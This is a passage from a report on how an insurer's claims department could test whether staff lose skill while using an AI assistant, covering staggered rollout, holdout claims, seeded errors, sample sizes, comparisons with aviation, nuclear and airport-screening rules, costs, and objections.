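The department then gives the assistant to 100 handlers at a time, in random order so that managers can't start with their most enthusiastic teams. Statisticians call this kind of staggered rollout a *stepped-wedge design*. Teams that share an office get the assistant together, because otherwise those still waiting might borrow it or pick up habits from their neighbours.

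The table shows how many months each group has used the assistant by the time of each test. The department also tests everyone at month 30.

| Test | Group A | Group B | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Month 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Month 12 | 12 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Month 18 | 18 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Month 24 | 24 | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| Month 36 | 36 | 30 | 24 | 18 |

At month 18 the department can compare people who have used the tool for 18, 12 and 6 months with people who have never had it. All take the same test in the same season, so a difficult set of files or a stormy winter would affect every group. In a before-and-after comparison, either could look like a loss of skill. Gan and Gan add that the analysis has to adjust for the date, because the share of teams with the tool rises over time.

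After month 18 every group has the tool, so comparing Group A with Group D shows only the effect of an extra 18 months of use. To keep a comparison going for longer, the department could randomly choose half the teams in each group to handle one claim in ten without AI. Gan and Gan suggest a separate randomised trial of training for a similar purpose. If the teams that practise keep their skill while the others lose it, the department has found that skill fades without practice and that practising this often prevents it. If both decline equally, practice may not help, or something other than the tool may be causing the decline.

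### Holdout tasks and seeded errors

Handlers may perform better on an announced test, when they are concentrating, than on a busy workday. The department therefore takes three measurements every six months.

| Measurement | Amount per handler | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Announced test, AI off | 25 files, 5 of them faulty | Skill when people are trying hard |
| Holdout claims, AI off | 20 of about 1,000 ordinary claims | Speed and quality in ordinary work |
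| Seeded errors, AI on | 7 faulty drafts among ordinary work | Whether people catch the assistant's mistakes |

The claims software picks the holdout claims at random, so nobody can save the easy ones for days without AI. A second handler, who doesn't know which claims are holdouts, checks a sample for mistakes.

Withholding the tool could harm customers if the assistant's decisions are better than the handler's. The department can avoid most of that harm by letting the handler decide first and then having the assistant check the decision before it goes out. *Managing the Human Fallback* lists this among the ways institutions keep people involved, but as practice rather than as a test. Handlers may take less care, though, if they know a check is coming.

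The department seeds errors by copying the assistant's real mistakes into new drafts. The software blocks any decision that contains a seeded error before it reaches a customer, and tells the handler straight afterwards that it was a test. The department also records how often handlers wrongly flag sound drafts.

The company should also run the test on the assistant alone. In Gan and Gan's example, the intermediate checker raises people's (d′)² from 2.71 to 8.96, a gain of 6.25. If the checker scored well above 6.25 on its own, people would be getting less from it than they could, perhaps because they defer to it or because it notices the same things they do. The company should repeat the checker's test on recent cases, since a falling score would show that the checker no longer suited the work, even if it had never had an outage.

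The department should decide how it will respond to the results before the first ones arrive. If scores on the announced test fall well below those of the teams still waiting, handlers probably need more practice. If only the work on holdout claims gets worse, the problem is more likely attention, and shorter checking sessions might help. If handlers do well without AI but miss the assistant's mistakes, the department should change how the tool presents its drafts. If skill holds steady for two years with much less practice, it probably fades slowly, and the department can test it less often.

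### How many cases does the department need?

Small tests give very uncertain answers. Gan and Gan use a standard approximation for the uncertainty in d′:

variance of d′ = H(1 − H) / [f × φ(z_H)²] + F(1 − F) / [c × φ(z_F)²]

H is the hit rate, F the false-alarm rate, f the number of faulty cases and c the number of clean ones. φ is the height of the bell curve at the z-score of each rate. With 100 faulty cases, 100 clean ones, 50% hits and 5% false alarms, the two parts are 0.0157 and 0.0447, which add up to 0.0604. The standard error is the square root of that sum, about 0.25. The estimate of d′ is 1.64, so at the same false-alarm rate the true hit rate could be anywhere from under a third to over two-thirds.

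Most of the uncertainty comes from the clean cases, because 100 of them produce only about five false alarms. Adding 300 clean cases would reduce the standard error to 0.16, while adding 300 faulty cases would reduce it only to 0.22. Clean cases are also easier to prepare because nobody has to invent a convincing mistake, although an expert still has to confirm that they are sound.

Suppose the department wants to detect a fall in the hit rate from 80% to 70%, with false alarms steady at 5%. That fall would lower d′ by 0.32. With 100 faulty and 100 clean cases in each test, the difference in d′ between two tests has a standard error of 0.36, so the department could easily miss the fall or see one that hadn't happened.

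A common formula gives the number of seeded errors needed in each period:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3] / (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 290

The 1.96 sets a 5% limit on the chance of seeing a change when there is none. The 0.84 gives the department an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size, which statisticians call 80% power.

| Fall in the share of errors caught | Seeded errors needed in each period |
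|---|---|
| From 80% to 60% | About 80 |
| From 80% to 70% | About 290 |
| From 80% to 75% | About 1,090 |

Spread over 400 people, 290 errors is less than one each. But the plan also compares groups of 100, and handlers in the same team tend to have similar habits, so ten results from one team are less informative than ten results from ten teams. If 2% of the variation in results lies between teams, comparing two groups of ten teams takes about 680 seeded errors per group, or roughly seven per handler. If 5% lies between teams, ten teams per group would be too few, however many errors were seeded. The department would then have to rely on each team's change from its own baseline, which removes lasting differences between teams.

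Repeated tests can also show how fast a skill fades. Gan and Gan propose a regression that predicts each score from the previous one and from the practice and training in between. Noise in the scores makes skill seem to fade faster than it does. If 90% of a skill survives from one test to the next, but only 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences in skill, a simple regression would give an estimate of 63%. To correct this, the department can split each test into two halves and use one half's score as an *instrument*, or statistical check, for the other.

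### New hires, outages and departures

The claims department hires about 60 people a year and needs a separate comparison to detect never-skilling among them. It could give a randomly chosen half the assistant from their first day and have the rest decide their first 300 claims without it. It would then test both groups without AI at six months, one year and two years after they joined.

Three years of hiring would put 90 recruits in each half, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations at the six-month test. With a single year's recruits, the gap would have to be about 0.7 for the same chance of detection. Even one year would give a much larger sample than the patent lawyers' trial, where only seven juniors without the tool completed the unassisted task. The department should also compare both halves with its record of earlier recruits, since the people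 training the new recruits may have changed their own habits.

Outages provide unplanned tests. The department logs when each outage begins and ends, and has experts check the quality of a random sample of the claims that handlers settled during it. The study of customer support agents had no such check. An outage is a weaker test than a planned one because, as Gan and Gan point out, a system change or an unusually difficult set of cases may cause both the outage and the poor work that follows. Riva and colleagues predict that outages will do more damage in teams where a shared AI tool has replaced the practice or the written records behind its answers. The department could check this by comparing outage results between teams with good and poor written records.

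Departures can distort the averages. In a team of ten, seven handlers might each catch 85% of errors and the other three 65%, for an average of 79%. If everyone gets worse by 5 points and the three weakest leave without being replaced, the average rises to 80% and the team appears to have improved. The department should report both the team's overall result and how the same people's scores have changed, and ask people to take a last test before they leave. After they leave, it should keep testing the team and track indicators of institutional memory, such as how well the team handles the kinds of cases a departed expert specialised in.

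### What a small firm can do

A firm with 12 claims handlers can't split them into four random groups, but it can still test whether they catch fewer seeded errors over time. One seeded error per handler per week comes to 312 in six months, enough to detect a 10-point fall in the share caught. Preparing that many would probably take too much of an expert's time. If the firm looks only for a 20-point fall, it needs about 80, or seven per handler.

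The firm could also pool its results over a year, or share test cases with similar firms through a trade association. *Using Threat Image Projection Data For Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, a study of airport baggage screeners, strongly suggests combining data to get a large enough sample. However, a yearly average can hide a recent decline, and an industry average can hide one firm's poor results.

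Even a small test can reveal a serious problem. If staff catch only 10 of 20 planted errors, the firm can be fairly confident that their true detection rate is below 80%. It can block risky payments or arrange practice for them before it knows whether AI is the cause. If the assistant goes down for an afternoon, the firm can have its best handler check every claim the other handlers settled during those hours. It could also switch the tool off for one afternoon every three months and run the same check.

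### Rules in nuclear power, aviation and airport security

Some industries have required practice or tests for decades. Under *Subpart F—Licenses* in the eCFR, the online code of American federal regulations, a nuclear reactor operator must work a minimum number of shifts each quarter to stay active. One who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision, including a full tour of the plant, before returning to normal duties. Operators also take an operating test every year and a written exam that the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, describes as biennial. Every year they practise emergencies such as a loss of coolant or electrical power, using a simulator for anything they can't do at the plant. The plant must keep their exam answers and test results until their licences come up for renewal.

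These rules combine a minimum amount of practice, a regular test and a supervised return. Gan and Gan suggest that companies borrow all three, but base the minimum on how many errors staff need to catch rather than on hours worked.

eCFR's *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification* requires airline pilots to have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft, or in an advanced simulator, within the previous 90 days. Pilots who miss the requirement must make three more under supervision, including one take-off with a simulated failure of the most critical engine. The rule ensures pilots have recent experience, but it doesn't specify how much of each flight they must fly by hand.

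*Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit by the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, found that the FAA, the aviation regulator, could not determine how often pilots flew manually. Officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time, but no industry-wide analysis supported the figure. Of the nine airlines the auditors visited, only two had analysed how much their pilots used autopilot, and two discouraged manual flying in normal conditions, although the FAA had urged airlines three years earlier to promote it. The audit doesn't describe current practice, because it is a decade old and the FAA had already adopted a rule requiring more manual flying in training from 2019. But it shows that even an industry with strict safety rules can encourage a skill for years without recording whether people use it.

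The auditors also cited a 2010 study of 30 experienced airline pilots. Most said they usually flew by hand below 10,000 feet, but their average scores on manual manoeuvres ranged from 2.4 to 3.2, below the FAA's standard of 4. Gan and Gan describe a study of 126 pilots in which recent practice predicted the quality of a manual landing approach better than total flying experience did. The claims department should likewise record how many claims each person has recently decided without AI, rather than rely on years of service.

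The closest match to the plan's seeded errors comes from airport security. Many airports use software that inserts images of guns, knives or bombs into X-rays of real passengers' bags and records whether the screener notices. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million of these test images, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The software added an image to 2.9% of bags and told screeners immediately whether they had spotted it.

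The researchers compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the same screeners. Screeners who found more of the planted images were also more likely to find the real items, but screeners caught a larger share of the images than of the real items. A claims department should therefore use seeded errors to track changes over time and shouldn't assume that a score of 90% means its staff catch 90% of real mistakes.

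At first, a screener needed about 93 test images for a score with a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation between people's scores reflected real differences. By the last six months, a screener needed 189. The average hit rate had risen above 90%, which left less room for good and excellent screeners to score differently. The screeners may have become more skilled or got to know the images. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average approaches 90%. They also had no usable record of false alarms, so they couldn't calculate d′.

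The European Union's *EC Regulation 2015/1998* (2015) required regular testing of X-ray screeners. In its original text, they must pass a standard image test at least every three years, and their employer must evaluate their work. They must also either spend six hours every six months on image training and testing or work with planted images from a library of at least 6,000. An insurer could start with a few hundred faulty files, but the size of that library shows how many images it takes to keep people from recognising the tests.

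### Do companies test AI-assisted office staff?

No company is publicly known to run repeated tests like these on office staff who use AI. The closest example is the trial in which patent lawyers did one task without the tool after three months. Some companies may test privately, particularly banks and insurers, which already check samples of finished work.

Companies seem worried about deskilling. The News International's *Is AI deskilling you?* (2026) reports that Boston Consulting Group surveyed more than 70 senior executives in June. Half said critical skills were eroding in their organisations, but only one in ten firms had a plan. The sample is small, BCG sells advice on such problems, and executives who have never tested their staff can give only an impression.

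Companies have mostly announced ways for employees to practice their skills. *Managing the Human Fallback* reports that Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem before using AI. *«Опасаются за развитие молодых сотрудников»* (Лубнина, 2026), a column in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports that Dropbox is looking into memory exercises and attention training to protect against "cognitive atrophy". Shell's rule seems more promising because it preserves part of the job, while getting better at a memory exercise may not help anyone settle a claim. Both companies would still need to test how well their employees work without AI to find out whether their approach had succeeded.

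### Objections to testing

The claims department's tests would take each handler just under eight hours a year. If an hour costs $40, that is about $125,000 across the department. Two full-time staff to prepare cases would add $128,000, and the extra practice for half the teams would add about $130,000. The total is about 1.5% of the department's $25.6 million payroll.

Waiting for the tool could cost more. If the assistant saves 5% of payroll after fees, giving it to the four groups six months apart costs the department about $960,000 compared with giving it to everyone at once. Few companies could train 400 people at once, so the actual cost is lower. Spacing the groups three months apart would halve the figure, but the last group would get the tool after nine months instead of 18, leaving no one to compare against. A company that won't wait that long can still take a baseline and randomise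 the practice, which would keep the most useful parts of the plan.

Some staff will resent working without a tool they like, as METR found when developers refused to join its second study. An employer can make a few hours of unaided work part of the job from the start, when people have less to give up. It should also record who avoids the tests and how they scored at baseline, because the average will look too good if the weakest handlers stay away.

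The assistant will change several times in three years. That matters less for the tests without AI, which can reuse the same kinds of case whichever model the company uses, but the seeded errors will need updating because a new model will make different mistakes. The department could keep a third of them the same in kind, so that it can compare results over time, and base the rest on recent failures. It should also log the date of every model change, so that it doesn't mistake a better or worse tool for a change in the staff.

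A low score may reflect a lack of effort, as it may have in the short fractions experiments. The department could offer a small reward for accuracy on the announced test and have some handlers work without AI for a week beforehand, so that they have time to adjust to losing it. A high score may also reflect more effort than handlers usually make. The auditors in the aviation case cited a NASA study suggesting that pilots' responses to predictable emergencies in training may not carry over to real flights. This is another reason to include holdout claims and unannounced errors.

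Planting errors also changes the behaviour it measures. People tend to miss things that rarely appear, and airports use test images partly to keep screeners alert. Planted errors could therefore make the claims department safer while hiding how careless its handlers would have become without them. Varying the number of planted errors between teams would show the size of this effect.

The more serious worry is that managers will use the results to punish individuals. Riva and colleagues recommend monitoring the organisation's competence rather than screening individual workers. Individual scores would also be unreliable. If claims handling were like baggage screening at its most favourable, seven seeded errors would give a reliability of only about 0.15, so a handler's score would be mostly luck. Buser and colleagues say that a test with personal consequences, such as compulsory retraining,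 should have a reliability of at least 0.8. That took an average of 214 images per screener, a number a claims handler would need 15 years to reach. The department should give people their own results privately and show managers only the figures for large groups.

Keeping the results away from pay and promotion also reduces the temptation to cheat. A pilot who carried out official evaluations told the American auditors that most pilots "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" during a graded check, to avoid mistakes. Office workers may also be tempted to consult a chatbot on their own phones during a test without AI. *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* (Hale, 2026) reports that employees are already lying to their employers about how much AI has helped them. The department can supervise the announced test, use each faulty file only once in any team and check for suspiciously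 fast answers. It can't stop handlers from warning each other about a planted draft, so it should send them different ones.
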